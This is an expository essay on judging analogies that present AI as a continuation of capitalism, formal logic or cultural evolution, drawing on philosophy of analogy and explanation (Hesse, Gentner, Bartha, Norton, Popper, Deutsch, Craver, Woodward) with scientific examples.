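# How comparisons of AI with capitalism, logic and cultural evolution are judged as explanations

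## The comparisons and the kinds of claim they make

People often try to make sense of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something older that they think they understand better. Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, held that capitalism and AI are fundamentally the same thing ("teleological" refers to the end towards which something tends). Another view is that AI completes a project in formal logic that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz began in the seventeenth century and George Boole took up in the nineteenth. Marquis, Papini and Prade give a cautious version of this view, in which AI grew out of a long process that included the formalization of reasoning. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, classed the large models of the 2020s with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

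These comparisons matter because people use them to decide what to expect from AI. Farrell and his co-authors infer that the history of print and markets is a better guide than worry about superintelligent agents. Land drew a much bleaker lesson in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, that human beings host the process for a time and do not control it. D'Ancona reports in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that the technology investor Marc Andreessen counts Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

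Each of the three comparisons fits the form "AI is a continuation of X", which can mean at least five things: an illustration, a lens, or a claim of shared structure, identity or descent. These need different kinds of evidence, so an argument can establish one without supporting the others.

### The things compared

Most recent comparisons concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a statistical model with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing, adjusting the numbers to make each word the human author used slightly more probable. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program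 scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Farrell and colleagues count tens of thousands of human raters. A scoring program might check whether a piece of code passes its tests.

Capital, in the ordinary sense, is wealth that its owners use to produce more wealth, such as machines, buildings and the money to buy them. Capitalism is the economic system in which private owners do this for profit and compete in markets. Lê points out in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)* that competition forces producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, which bring in further profits to reinvest. This is the part of capitalism that matters most for a comparison with AI.

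Land uses the word more narrowly. For him capital is nothing more than a self-amplifying circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other on, and anything that can reliably feed this acceleration is capital by its very essence. Anyone who accepts that definition must count AI as capital as soon as it reliably speeds up the circuit, whatever else economists or engineers may find out about it. (Even then, AI would be a kind of capital. It would not follow that capital is a kind of AI.)

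Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises because of their form alone, so someone can check an argument without knowing what its terms refer to. Boole turned such arguments into algebra. In an example from Chris Dixon's essay *How Aristotle Created the Computer*, hosted by the venture capital firm a16z, "All men are mortal" becomes x = x × y, where x is the class of men, y is the class of mortals and x × y is everything in both. Leibniz had hoped to go further. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* recounts that he wanted a notation that could express any proposition and a calculus for working out which propositions were true.

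Cultural evolution is change in what a population knows, believes and does, caused by people learning from one another and copying some ideas and practices more than others. A cultural technology, such as writing, print or a library catalogue, is a means of storing, passing on or reorganising what people have learned. The two are easy to confuse. A printing press affects which ideas spread and how fast, but cultural evolution is the copying and selecting that people do, with or without a press.

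"AI" also means different things in different comparisons. Marquis and colleagues mean a field of research that officially began in the mid-1950s. Land, speaking in 2014, years before today's chatbots, meant a historical process that he expects to end in machine intelligence beyond the human level. Farrell and colleagues mean existing language models and their counterparts for images and video, and they explicitly exclude robots and possible future agents. Developers have since built many agents from language models by letting them use tools and act over many steps, so that boundary is less clear than it was in early 2025. Evidence about one of these three subjects may not apply to the others.

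### Five readings of one sentence

The differences between the readings are easier to see in an example from outside the debate, "the heart is a pump". The pump is the source, the familiar thing the comparison starts from, and the heart is the target, the thing the comparison is meant to help us understand. A mapping lists which part or relation in the source corresponds to which in the target. Here the pump's cylinder corresponds to the heart's ventricle, the piston and its motor to the muscular wall, the inlet and outlet valves to the heart's valves, and the pipes to the blood vessels. Some features have no counterpart, such as the pump's off switch and the heart's ability to grow with the body.

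A teacher who tells ten-year-olds that the heart is a pump may only want to give them a picture. The sentence is then an illustration, judged only by whether the children come away with roughly the right idea. Children who had never seen a pump would need a different comparison, even though their hearts work the same way.

A cardiologist may use the sentence "the heart is a pump" as a lens, a way of describing something that directs attention usefully but does not itself settle what must or cannot happen. It leads her to ask about pressure, leaks and backflow. It doesn't lead her to ask about hormones, although the heart secretes one that acts on the kidneys. We can judge a lens by what its users find that other people miss, and by what they overlook. Pasquinelli (2026) uses a lens of this kind for AI. In *Vectors for Workers*, he says his earlier book used the labour theory of automation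 (roughly, the view that machines take their design from the way people had already divided up the work) "as a lens to read AI". He now wants to bring in other theories as well. A person can use several lenses, so adding theories doesn't undermine his earlier use of this one. It would be more awkward for someone who had claimed to have found the one cause of automation.

A stronger claim is that the source and target share a structure, meaning that the same abstract relations hold in both, whatever they are made of. The comparison of the heart to a pump fits this claim well. If a ventricle pushes out a volume V at each beat and beats n times a minute, the flow is V × n. For an adult at rest, that is about 70 millilitres times 70 beats, or close to five litres a minute. The same formula gives the output of a piston pump with a 70-millilitre cylinder. A leaking outlet valve also reduces the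 forward flow in both, if nothing else changes. Evidence for or against such a claim therefore comes from measuring whether the relations hold on both sides and whether corresponding changes have corresponding effects.

As a16z relates, the engineer Claude Shannon saw that the theory he needed for electrical circuits was "exactly analogous to the calculus of propositions". Two switches in series let current through only if both are closed, just as "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and two switches in parallel behave like "A or B". This is an unusually clear case because the mapping is exact and anyone can test it with a battery and a bulb. But it leaves many other questions about circuits open. For example, the two switches on a staircase light obey Boole's algebra, but that doesn't show that the circuit reasons.

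A claim of identity is the claim that source and target are one process, or two instances of one mechanism, where a mechanism is the parts, activities and organisation that produce a phenomenon. A heart and a cellar pump are two separate objects, so they could be identical only in mechanism, and whether they are depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Both have a chamber that fills, shrinks and empties through one-way valves. But in the heart the work comes from muscle cells that contract when an electrical signal reaches them, and in the pump it comes from a motor that turns a crank. One has to look inside to find this difference, because the same formula for flow holds for both. An implanted pump can also do much of the heart's job by a different mechanism. In some patients with heart failure, its spinning rotor moves several litres of blood a minute without strokes, and many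 of these patients have hardly any pulse.

The last kind of claim is descent, which says that the target grew historically out of the source. The evidence for it is historical: what came first, who learned from whom, and what passed from one to the other and by what route. Read as a claim of descent, "the heart is a pump" is false, because animals had hearts hundreds of millions of years before anybody built a pump, but the arithmetic of flow still holds.

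Chemistry and alchemy show the reverse. The case that chemistry descends from alchemy is strong. Chemists took over the alchemists' stills, crucibles and many of their methods of purifying substances, and Robert Boyle, whom historians usually count among the founders of chemistry, spent years trying to transmute metals. But this descent does not make chemistry alchemy, or mean that the two explain anything in the same way. Chemists explain a reaction as a rearrangement of atoms that does not change one element into another, whereas alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold with a philosopher's stone.

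The readings are partly dependent on each other. Two instances of one mechanism must share the relations that belong to that mechanism, so a failure of shared structure also counts against identity. Shared structure does not establish identity, however, as the example of the implanted rotor shows for flow. Descent can be a reason to look for shared structure, because copies tend to keep some features of the original, but descent does not guarantee it.

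### Mixed readings in the literature

Writers rarely say which reading they intend, and many use more than one. The title of Land's 2014 talk is a claim of identity. But in the talk he credits the writer Kevin Kelly with connecting analogies across many fields, including market economies and computational research, and asks his audience whether they see a historical convergence between research on intelligent machines and the politics of deregulated markets. Neither analogy nor convergence amounts to identity, since analogies involve at most shared structure and converging things are still distinct.

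Land's interpreters divide in the same way. Lê, in conversation with him, speaks of the idea that capitalism and AI are "in some sense structurally isomorphic", which means that a one-to-one mapping between them preserves the relations on each side. The philosophy blogger The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, takes Land to mean strict identity (A = A) and then asks how anyone could know this. The concept of capitalism does not contain the concept of AI in the way that "bachelor" contains "unmarried", so experience would have to confirm the thesis, but Land asserts it as though it were true by definition. The blogger answers that future events will reveal it to have been true by definition all along, which leaves the identity claim without evidence that anyone can check now. The claim that Lê reports is easier to test, because one can ask for the mapping and check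 each correspondence.

The literature on logic usually presents AI as a descendant of logic, but the wording often suggests a stronger claim. Trzęsicki credits Leibniz with opening the period in which AI could count as part of science, a historical claim that leaves open how any later machine works. Davis calls computers in general engines of logic that embody the concepts of Leibniz, Boole and Kurt Gödel, which is a claim about what the machines are. The opening of Dixon's essay proposes that the history of computers "is better understood as a history of ideas", an approach for historians, but the headline makes the stronger claim that Aristotle created the computer. In his title, *No, Aristotle Did Not ‘Create’ The Computer*, Chopra (2017) objected to that verb. A historian could agree with him and still find Dixon's approach useful.

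Calling AI the "completion" of Leibniz's project claims more than descent, since a project can have descendants that do not finish it. Antikythera describes Leibniz's grand idea as having died slowly over the centuries. If that is right, AI may well descend from the attempt to formalize reasoning without being what Leibniz was after. To show that AI completes his project, one would have to compare what he wanted the calculus to do with what present systems do.

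Farrell and colleagues use several of the readings in a few pages. They call large models "analogous" to print and markets. They also say that the models *are* cultural and social technologies, which is a claim about what kind of thing they are. Finally, they point out that the models could not exist if the Internet had not made the products of writing, print and film available in machine-readable form. This dependence is easy to document and supports a claim of descent, but it has no bearing on whether a model does to sentences what a market does to information about supply and demand. Finding that out would require comparing how each produces its summary and what each leaves out.

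## How an analogy can support a conclusion

Farrell and his co-authors use the history of print and markets to judge what large models are likely to do. This is a very old form of argument, in which a source S has features A and B, a target T also has A, and so T probably has B.

An argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion, and some are no good at all. For example, Earth orbits the Sun and has life, but nobody would expect life on Mercury just because it also orbits the Sun. The philosopher Thomas Reid offered a fuller version of the argument in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), he noted that the other planets also get their light from the Sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to think they might have inhabitants.

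### Why counting similarities does not work

One might hope to strengthen such an argument by adding similarities. John Stuart Mill even proposed a way to calculate how much they add. If two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, he thought, there is a probability of 0.9 that the second has any further property of the first. (He meant this for cases where we know a good deal about both things, and he dismissed Reid's argument because we know too little about the planets.)

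But the result depends on how we divide up the properties. Suppose we count four similarities between Earth and Mars (both orbit the Sun, have at least one moon, rotate and have gravity) and two differences (Mars has much thinner air and no oceans). They then share four out of six properties, or 67%. Someone else might split "orbits the Sun" into "follows an ellipse", "takes a fixed time over each circuit" and "gets its light from the Sun", which raises the score to six out of eight, or 75%. The calculation also treats the known properties as a random sample of all properties, but in practice people list similarities or differences depending on whether they want the conclusion.

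Some real similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", among lines. Every swan is the same colour as itself. If one swan is the same colour as another, the second is the same colour as the first, and if the second is the same colour as a third, so is the first. The same is true of length among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so, because these logical properties have nothing to do with why swans gather. To judge an analogy, we need to know whether the shared feature has anything to do with the feature we infer from it.

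### Hesse's two directions

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse put the features of the source in one column and the corresponding features of the target in another, and sorted the rows with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features known to be shared, and the negative analogy of the features known to differ. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. Predictions come from these features because they are the ones still to be investigated.

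In such a table, each row shows a similarity or difference between the domains, and each column shows relations within one domain, such as one feature causing another. Hesse required that the shared features be causally connected, in the source, to the feature we want to infer, and that we have no strong reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. She also required some similarity that people could observe before they had a theory of either domain, and no known difference in anything essential to the causal connection.

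The analogy between heat and a fluid failed this last requirement. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as water flows downhill, and physicists learned a lot by treating it as a fluid. But the amount of water is conserved as it flows, whereas James Joule and others showed in the mid-nineteenth century that mechanical work can turn into heat. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so in Hesse's view the analogy was no longer acceptable.

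### From sound to light

The comparison of sound with light shows both how much her account explains and where it runs out. A physicist of the 1850s could have filled in the columns roughly like this:

| Sound (source) | Light (target) | Status in the 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| A cliff sends back an echo | A mirror sends back a reflection | Positive |
| Pitch depends on the frequency of the wave | Colour depends on the frequency of the wave | Positive |
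| Sound spreads round corners | Light spreads very slightly round edges | Positive |
| Two sounds can cancel each other out | Two beams can produce a dark band | Positive |
| Air moves to and fro along the line of travel | The oscillation runs across the line of travel | Negative |
| Air carries the wave | An ether carries the wave? | Neutral |

The rows about wave behaviour are connected by how waves behave in the source, sound. When two sound waves meet, their displacements add, so a push from one and an equal pull from the other leave the air still. Waves also spread out behind an obstacle, and longer waves spread more. Someone who knows this and suspects that light is also a wave has good reason to look for places where two beams cancel. Thomas Young found them in the early nineteenth century, as dark bands where two beams overlapped. The analogy also helps explain why we can hear but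 not see round corners, since middle C has a wavelength of more than a metre and green light has one of about half a thousandth of a millimetre.

The mismatch in the negative row did limited harm to the analogy between light and sound. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens tried to treat light like sound, as pulses that run lengthwise through fine particles. He could not make this fit the mathematics, as Hugh Aldersley-Williams recounts in a passage quoted in Science-Education-Research's *light travels as impulses between particles in the ether*. Once physicists accepted that light oscillates crosswise, they could keep the reasoning about cancellation, because crosswise displacements can also add up to zero.

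The analogy between sound and light did much worse on the question of a medium. If you pump the air out of a jar containing a ringing bell, the sound fades but you can still see the bell. Physicists took this to mean that light travels through something the pump can't remove, which they called the ether. This was a sensible inference, since air carries sound, water carries water waves, and nobody knew of a wave that travelled through nothing. But in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and did not find them, and in 1905 Albert Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. Light is an oscillation of electric and magnetic fields that needs no material to carry it.

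Hesse's causal requirement would not have prevented the mistaken inference to the ether. The philosopher John Norton observes in *The Material Theory of Induction* that the wave motion and the supposed medium are causally connected, so the inference meets the requirement. With hindsight, we can see that the rule for adding displacements holds whatever is oscillating, so Young's result gave no extra support to the ether. But a physicist in 1850 had no example to show her that waves could exist without a medium.

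Norton also questions the row on pitch and colour, which Hesse treated as a similarity people can observe without theory. To match the two exactly we need numbers for both, and the number for colour comes from the wave theory of light, so the row can't count as independent evidence that light is a wave. The row on echoes and mirrors can count as independent evidence, because people noticed that likeness long before they had a theory of either.

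In other cases, Hesse's requirement of a causal link is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, among them a crooked path, a cracking noise and the power to melt metals. Pointed pieces of metal attract electricity in the laboratory, so he suggested that they might attract lightning too, and called for an experiment. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good because the properties regularly occurred together.

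### What kind of connection is enough?

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) looked at the pattern of relations rather than requiring observable likeness, as Hesse had. An attribute belongs to one thing, as in "the cliff is grey". A relation links two or more things, as in "the wave hits the cliff". Relations can also link other relations, as in "the wave returns because it hits the cliff". Gentner's systematicity principle is that a feature is more likely to carry over to the target if it belongs to a connected system of relations than if it is isolated. So we carry over the link between wavelength and spreading, but not the cliff's colour.

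Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the descriptions, not their content, so a computer program can apply them. The theory has wide support as an account of how people match up two situations, but that does not show that it picks out good arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample based on work by Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so there might be simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which makes life more likely then than today. But the systematicity principle favours life on Mars today, because present-day Mars is frozen like Antarctica and so matches it more systematically. Under the principle, the shared cold strengthens the analogy as one more connected feature, even though cold hinders life.

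Paul Bartha's "articulation model", which he discusses in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), has two requirements. First, the person making the argument must state a prior association, meaning an explicit connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. This can be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical correlation, so the model allows Franklin's argument. Second, there must be potential for generalization, meaning no compelling reason to think that the connection can't extend to the target. Bartha also wrote the encyclopedia entry, so its criticisms of rival theories come from a party to the dispute.

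To apply this, Bartha lists the features of the source that are critical to the connection. At least one of them must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none of them may be known to lack one. He gives an example from geometry. Of all rectangles with a perimeter of 20, the 5 × 5 square has the largest area, 25; a 4 × 6 rectangle has only 24. By analogy, we might guess that of all boxes whose edges have the same total length, the cube has the largest volume. In the proof for rectangles, the sides x and y add up to a constant c, the area is x(c − x), and calculus shows that this is greatest when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof needs a formula for area, a fixed sum of sides and a method of finding a maximum. Boxes have a counterpart for each, so the guess deserves an attempt at a proof. (It is true.)

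If an analogy passes Bartha's tests, its conclusion is plausible, in the sense that it deserves investigation, but not necessarily probable. Someone who expects AI to follow the course of print would have to say which features of print produced the effects in question, then check that AI has at least one of those features and is not known to lack any of them.

Norton doubts that general tests of this kind can ever be enough. Simple rules allow bad arguments, and in his view each refinement still leaves something to unguided judgment. He thinks an analogical inference gets its justification from a particular fact about the two domains, which he calls the fact of analogy. We may have to conjecture this fact at first, but we find out whether it holds by investigating the domains, not by weighing similarities against differences.

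He takes one of his examples from nuclear physics, where in the 1930s physicists began to treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, and they assumed that a nucleus has a similar energy proportional to its surface area, while the electrical repulsion between its protons tends to break it up. They calculated that a nucleus with Z protons, and A protons and neutrons in total, becomes unstable when Z²/A reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium, Z²/A is 92²/238, or about 35.6, which is near enough to the limit to explain why uranium nuclei can split. But when John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf compared the model's energy levels with measurements, the predicted levels were too far apart. The physicists found out which calculations about drops also worked for nuclei, rather than trying to decide whether a nucleus is like a drop overall.

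### Mountains and seas on the Moon

Two inferences about the Moon can test these accounts, because both have the Earth as source and the Moon as target, but only one was correct. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that points of light appeared on the dark part of the Moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grew until they joined it. On Earth, the rising Sun lights the mountain tops before the plains, so he concluded that the Moon has mountains. He also estimated their height. Some peaks lit up while they were still a twentieth of the Moon's diameter from the edge of the sunlight. If the Moon's radius is 1,000 miles, that distance is 100 miles, and the peak is √(1,000² + 100²), or about 1,005 miles, from the Moon's centre. The peak is therefore about five miles high, though Galileo gave a figure of four.

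The Moon also has large, smooth, dark patches, which are plains of solidified lava. Galileo thought that the Earth's oceans would look darker than its land from far away, and seventeenth-century astronomers named the patches *maria*, Latin for "seas".

Counting similarities can't show whether the inference to mountains on the Moon is stronger than the inference to water, because the overall likeness of Earth and Moon is the same for both. Hesse's causal requirement doesn't decide between them either. On Earth, height makes a peak catch the light early and water makes an area look dark, and in 1610 nobody knew of a difference that ruled out either cause on the Moon. Gentner's principle favours the mountains, because height, the direction of the sunlight, the moment when a peak lights up and its distance from the edge form a connected system, while darkness is close to being an isolated attribute.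 This is correct, but the case of Mars gives us reason not to rely on the principle.

By Bartha's tests, both conclusions were plausible in 1610. The case for seas was weaker, because dark rock also looks dark from a distance, but it was still worth investigating. Norton would be stricter. The argument for mountains relies on the fact that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way on the Earth and the Moon. The argument for seas would need a fact such as "large, smooth, dark areas are water", and nobody had independent reason to believe that this was true on the Moon. Norton grants that Galileo was also taking a risk with mountains, since Galileo himself suspected that a layer of dense vapour surrounded the Moon, which might have bent the light and produced something like a mirage. The two arguments therefore differed in how much evidence there was in 1610 for the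 fact each one needed.

Bartha and Norton disagree more sharply about cases where nobody yet has a fact to point to. When hydrogen glows, it gives off light at a few separate frequencies. A plucked string gives off separate frequencies too, in whole-number ratios, so some nineteenth-century physicists guessed that atoms vibrate in a similar way and looked for such ratios in the light. George Johnstone Stoney noticed that three of hydrogen's four visible lines have frequencies in the ratio 20 : 27 : 32. On the same scale, however, the remaining line comes at 30.24, and quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation of all four. (The ratio was also weaker evidence than it looks, because with numbers as large as these one can get close to almost any set of frequencies.)

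Bartha objects that on Norton's account these physicists had no warrant for their guess. It would have been warranted only if atoms vibrate as strings or tuning forks do, which was what they wanted to find out. Bartha thinks the guess was reasonable until the evidence went against it, and that a theory which cannot allow for this leaves out much of what scientists do with analogies. He seems to be right about this. Norton's account better explains why an inference was sound once we know the facts, but Bartha's is more useful for deciding what to investigate next.

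### What the analogy adds once the fact is known

If Norton is right about the licensing fact, the analogy may seem unnecessary. If we know that everything with feature A has feature B, we can infer "T has B" from "T has A" without mentioning S. Norton accepts much of this for the case of the Moon. The Earth was a convenient example, but Galileo's argument depended on the laws of light and shadow. He could instead have used a person turning towards a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face. In the nineteenth century, the logician Stanley Jevons had already advised people to look for the general law behind an analogy rather than settle for the analogy itself.

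The objection does not hold for licensing facts that yield the conclusion only when combined with the source. The computer scientists Todd Davies and Stuart Russell considered rules of this kind, which specify what a feature depends on but not its value. For instance, we might know that a buyer's valuation of a used car depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. We can't work out her valuation from that alone, but if she values one car at $8,000 and a second car matches it in all six respects, she should value the second at $8,000 too.

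We rarely have such a rule when we first draw an analogy, and the more general reply is that analogies help us find the facts that would justify them. We usually know more about the source than about the target, as Hesse pointed out in a passage reproduced in CAUSEweb's *Hesse on Models*, so following up the analogy can show us ways to extend our theory of the target. Bartha likewise thinks that in many cases the reasoning aims at the general fact rather than starting from it.

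In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which he had previously seen only with morphine. The resemblance gave him a reason to pick this compound over others and to test it for pain relief rather than another effect. He had this reason even though he had no law connecting curled tails with pain relief and no complete list of what determines a drug's effects.

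But the analogy gave him no new evidence about pain. An analogy mostly rearranges what we already know, so many philosophers hesitate to say that it confirms a hypothesis, even when it gives good grounds for taking the hypothesis seriously. The evidence that meperidine relieves pain came later, from trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people.

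## What separates an explanatory theory from a useful lens

When the trials showed that meperidine relieves pain, nobody knew why. In the 1970s, researchers found receptors on nerve cells that both morphine and meperidine bind to. Pharmacologists then had an explanatory theory, which is an account of what produces a phenomenon. Because it identifies a cause, such a theory rules out some outcomes. This one rules out pain relief from either drug when the receptors are blocked, and naloxone, which blocks them, does stop both drugs from working.

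A lens does not have to meet this standard, but it can give the same feeling of understanding as a theory, so philosophers have looked for tests that don't rely on that feeling. Five of them matter most for comparisons like "AI is a continuation of capitalism". Each sorts some cases correctly but is less reliable on others.

### What the account rules out

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), Karl Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler had not seen the child, but he immediately explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed the new case had made it thousand-and-one-fold.

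Popper objected that the theory would have fitted any child. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, so the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression and the second has achieved sublimation. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that would have counted against either theory.

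He concluded that a good scientific theory is a prohibition. It forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better it is. Albert Einstein's theory of gravitation does well by this standard. It implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, or a two-thousandth of a degree. In 1919 Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse, so that astronomers could compare their positions with photographs taken at night. If the stars had not shifted at all, the theory would have been wrong. (Popper admits in a footnote that Newton's physics gives about half the shift if light consists of particles, so the astronomers also had to tell 1.75 from about 0.87.)

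A theory rarely rules anything out by itself. We can't predict where Uranus will be from Newton's law of gravitation without also listing the other bodies that pull on it. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept the law and added a planet to the list, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Adding the planet was reasonable because the search for it could have failed. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem drew the general lesson that we always test theories in groups. *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method* adds that to refute a theory, we would also need to be certain of the observation that contradicts it, and we never are.

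An account can also rule out many outcomes without explaining anything. A sailor who trusts his barometer rules out fine weather after a sharp fall in pressure, but the barometer does not explain the storm. This is compatible with Popper's view, since he was asking what makes a theory scientific, not what makes it explanatory.

### Details that are hard to change

The physicist David Deutsch (2009), in the talk *A new way to explain explanation*, asked why people's understanding of the world changed so slowly for tens of thousands of years and then so quickly within a few centuries. He answered that people began to insist on explanations that are hard to vary. According to *Hard-to-Vary Explanations*, a page on his idea, an explanation is hard to vary when the phenomenon constrains every part of it, so that changing any detail makes the whole explanation fail.

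In the Greek myth of the seasons, Hades kidnaps Persephone. A deal frees her but requires her to return to him in the underworld for part of every year, and while she is away her mother, Demeter, grieves and lets nothing grow. A different goddess, kidnapper or deal would have explained the seasons equally well. If a Greek had learned that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter, he could have kept the myth by saying that Demeter's grief only chills the land around her.

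Astronomers explain the seasons by the 23.4° tilt of the Earth's axis. At Athens, 38° north of the equator, the noon Sun is therefore 90 − 38 + 23.4 = 75.4° above the horizon at midsummer and 90 − 38 − 23.4 = 28.6° at midwinter. The sunlight falling on level ground is proportional to the sine of this angle, so Athens gets about twice as much at noon in June as in December (0.97 against 0.48). Melbourne, 38° south, gets about twice as much in December as in June. Video Highlight's *David Deutsch*, a summary of the talk, lists this difference between the hemispheres among the tilt's predictions. The tilt also puts the Arctic Circle at 90 − 23.4 = 66.6° north. Reducing the tilt to 15° to account for a mild winter in Athens would therefore move the Arctic Circle to 75° north.

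A forum post about the talk, *David Deutsch*, argues that requiring explanations to be hard to vary is the same as Occam's razor, since an explanation with fewer adjustable parts is harder to vary. The two standards often give the same result, but "the gods wish it" has very few parts and is still easy to vary, because we can replace the gods with almost anything.

The light from glowing hydrogen, which Stoney tried to explain by analogy with a vibrating string, poses a more serious problem. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of its visible lines, which in nanometres is 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4). Setting n to 3 gives 656, the red line, and setting it to 4 gives 486, the blue-green one. If we change the 4 in the formula to a 5, the red line moves to 820, which is infrared. The formula is therefore very hard to vary, but the philosopher Carl Craver points out in *When mechanistic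 models explain* that it doesn't explain why the lines are where they are. Deutsch could reply that his standard is for choosing between accounts of what is going on, and that the formula isn't one. That seems fair, but then we need another way to recognise such an account.

### Parts that exist

Craver says that a model explains a phenomenon when it describes the real parts that produce it, what they do and how they are organised, though he allows that there may be other kinds of explanation. Describing parts that *could* have produced it is not enough. He calls a loosely constrained guess about the parts a how-possibly model. A how-plausibly model fits what we know about the parts so far, and a how-actually model describes the parts that actually produce the phenomenon. For example, two sticks marked in logarithms can multiply 2 by 3 correctly, but they don't explain how most people multiply.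 You slide one stick along the other to add 0.301 to 0.477, then read off the number whose logarithm is 0.778, which is 6.

His main example is the nerve impulse. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 60 to 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and falls back as sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the giant nerve fibre of the squid, and in 1952 they published equations that reproduce the impulse's shape, size, speed and threshold.

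Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained why the membrane lets ions through when it does. Their equation for the sodium current contains the expression m³h, which we can read as the probability that three particles in the membrane have moved into an open position while a fourth is not blocking the way. They had a mechanism like this in mind, but they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for it, since equations of a very different form would probably have worked as well.

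For years afterwards, the idea of an ion "channel" was so speculative that senior scientists at meetings asked anyone who used the word to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism. Then researchers isolated the channels, which are proteins, sequenced them, mutated them, blocked them with drugs and recorded the current through single channels. In Craver's view, a part is real if we can detect it by several independent methods and use it to change other things. It must also exist under the relevant conditions and make a difference to the phenomenon.

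He also warns about filler terms, such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which name an activity without saying what it consists of. They do no harm as placeholders, but people forget that they are placeholders. Someone who says that markets and language models both "process information" still has to explain what each of them does.

The demand for parts also faces hard cases. Philip Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, imagines a city where, over a century, about 104 boys are born for every 100 girls. One could in principle trace every sperm, egg and pregnancy, but that would not explain well why the ratio is so steady. Evolutionary biologists have a better explanation. If one sex were scarcer among adults, its members would have more children on average, so parents inclined to produce that sex would have more grandchildren. Selection therefore pushes the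 numbers towards equality at reproductive age, and because more boys than girls die before then, more boys have to be born.

One could also call selection a mechanism, but then the word would no longer mean that we have examined something's inner workings. Psychology may offer other examples of explanation without a mechanism. According to *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, some models of how people recognise and categorise objects meet the standards for good explanations without being mechanistic.

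### What would change

The philosopher James Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, holds that an explanation must answer a range of "what if things had been different?" questions by showing how the outcome would change if an intervention changed the factors it cites. An intervention on a factor is a change that affects the outcome, if at all, only through that factor, and that is not correlated with the outcome's other causes. Hitchcock and Woodward note that controlled experiments are attempts to approximate such interventions.

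The barometer fails the test because turning its needle by hand does not bring on a storm. Falling air pressure causes both the needle's usual movement and the storm. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" also fails, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime.

Suppose that a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser, and that each extra litre of water adds two centimetres. This relation explains differences in height if it still holds when we vary the water ourselves. It can explain them even though it breaks down if we flood the plant or, in Woodward's example, heat it to 1,000 °C. Woodward calls a relation invariant over the range of changes in which it holds, and the wider the range, the deeper the explanation. Even Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, breaks down at very small distances, so he regards the difference between it and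 the rule about plants as one of degree.

He cautions that a generalisation can correctly describe many different kinds of system without being invariant. Even if markets, cultures and neural networks all fit some description, we have not yet learned what would happen if we changed something in any of them.

The law of refraction passes the test for one question but not for another. A beam that enters water at 30° from the vertical continues at about 22°, and one that enters at 45° continues at about 32°. The law therefore explains why the first beam continues at about 22° rather than 32°. But as Craver observes, it does not explain why light bends at all.

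Some explanations don't seem to involve interventions. Kitcher describes a party trick in which someone loops a telephone cord round a pair of scissors so that it looks knotted. Someone who doesn't begin with the right twist can struggle for hours to free them. A topological fact about which sequences of moves can free the scissors explains the failure. We could loop the cord differently, but we could not intervene to make the same loops come undone without the twist. Woodward assumes in his 1997 paper that all explanation is causal. *General Interventionist Theory* tries to extend his approach to non-causal explanations, especially in mathematics.

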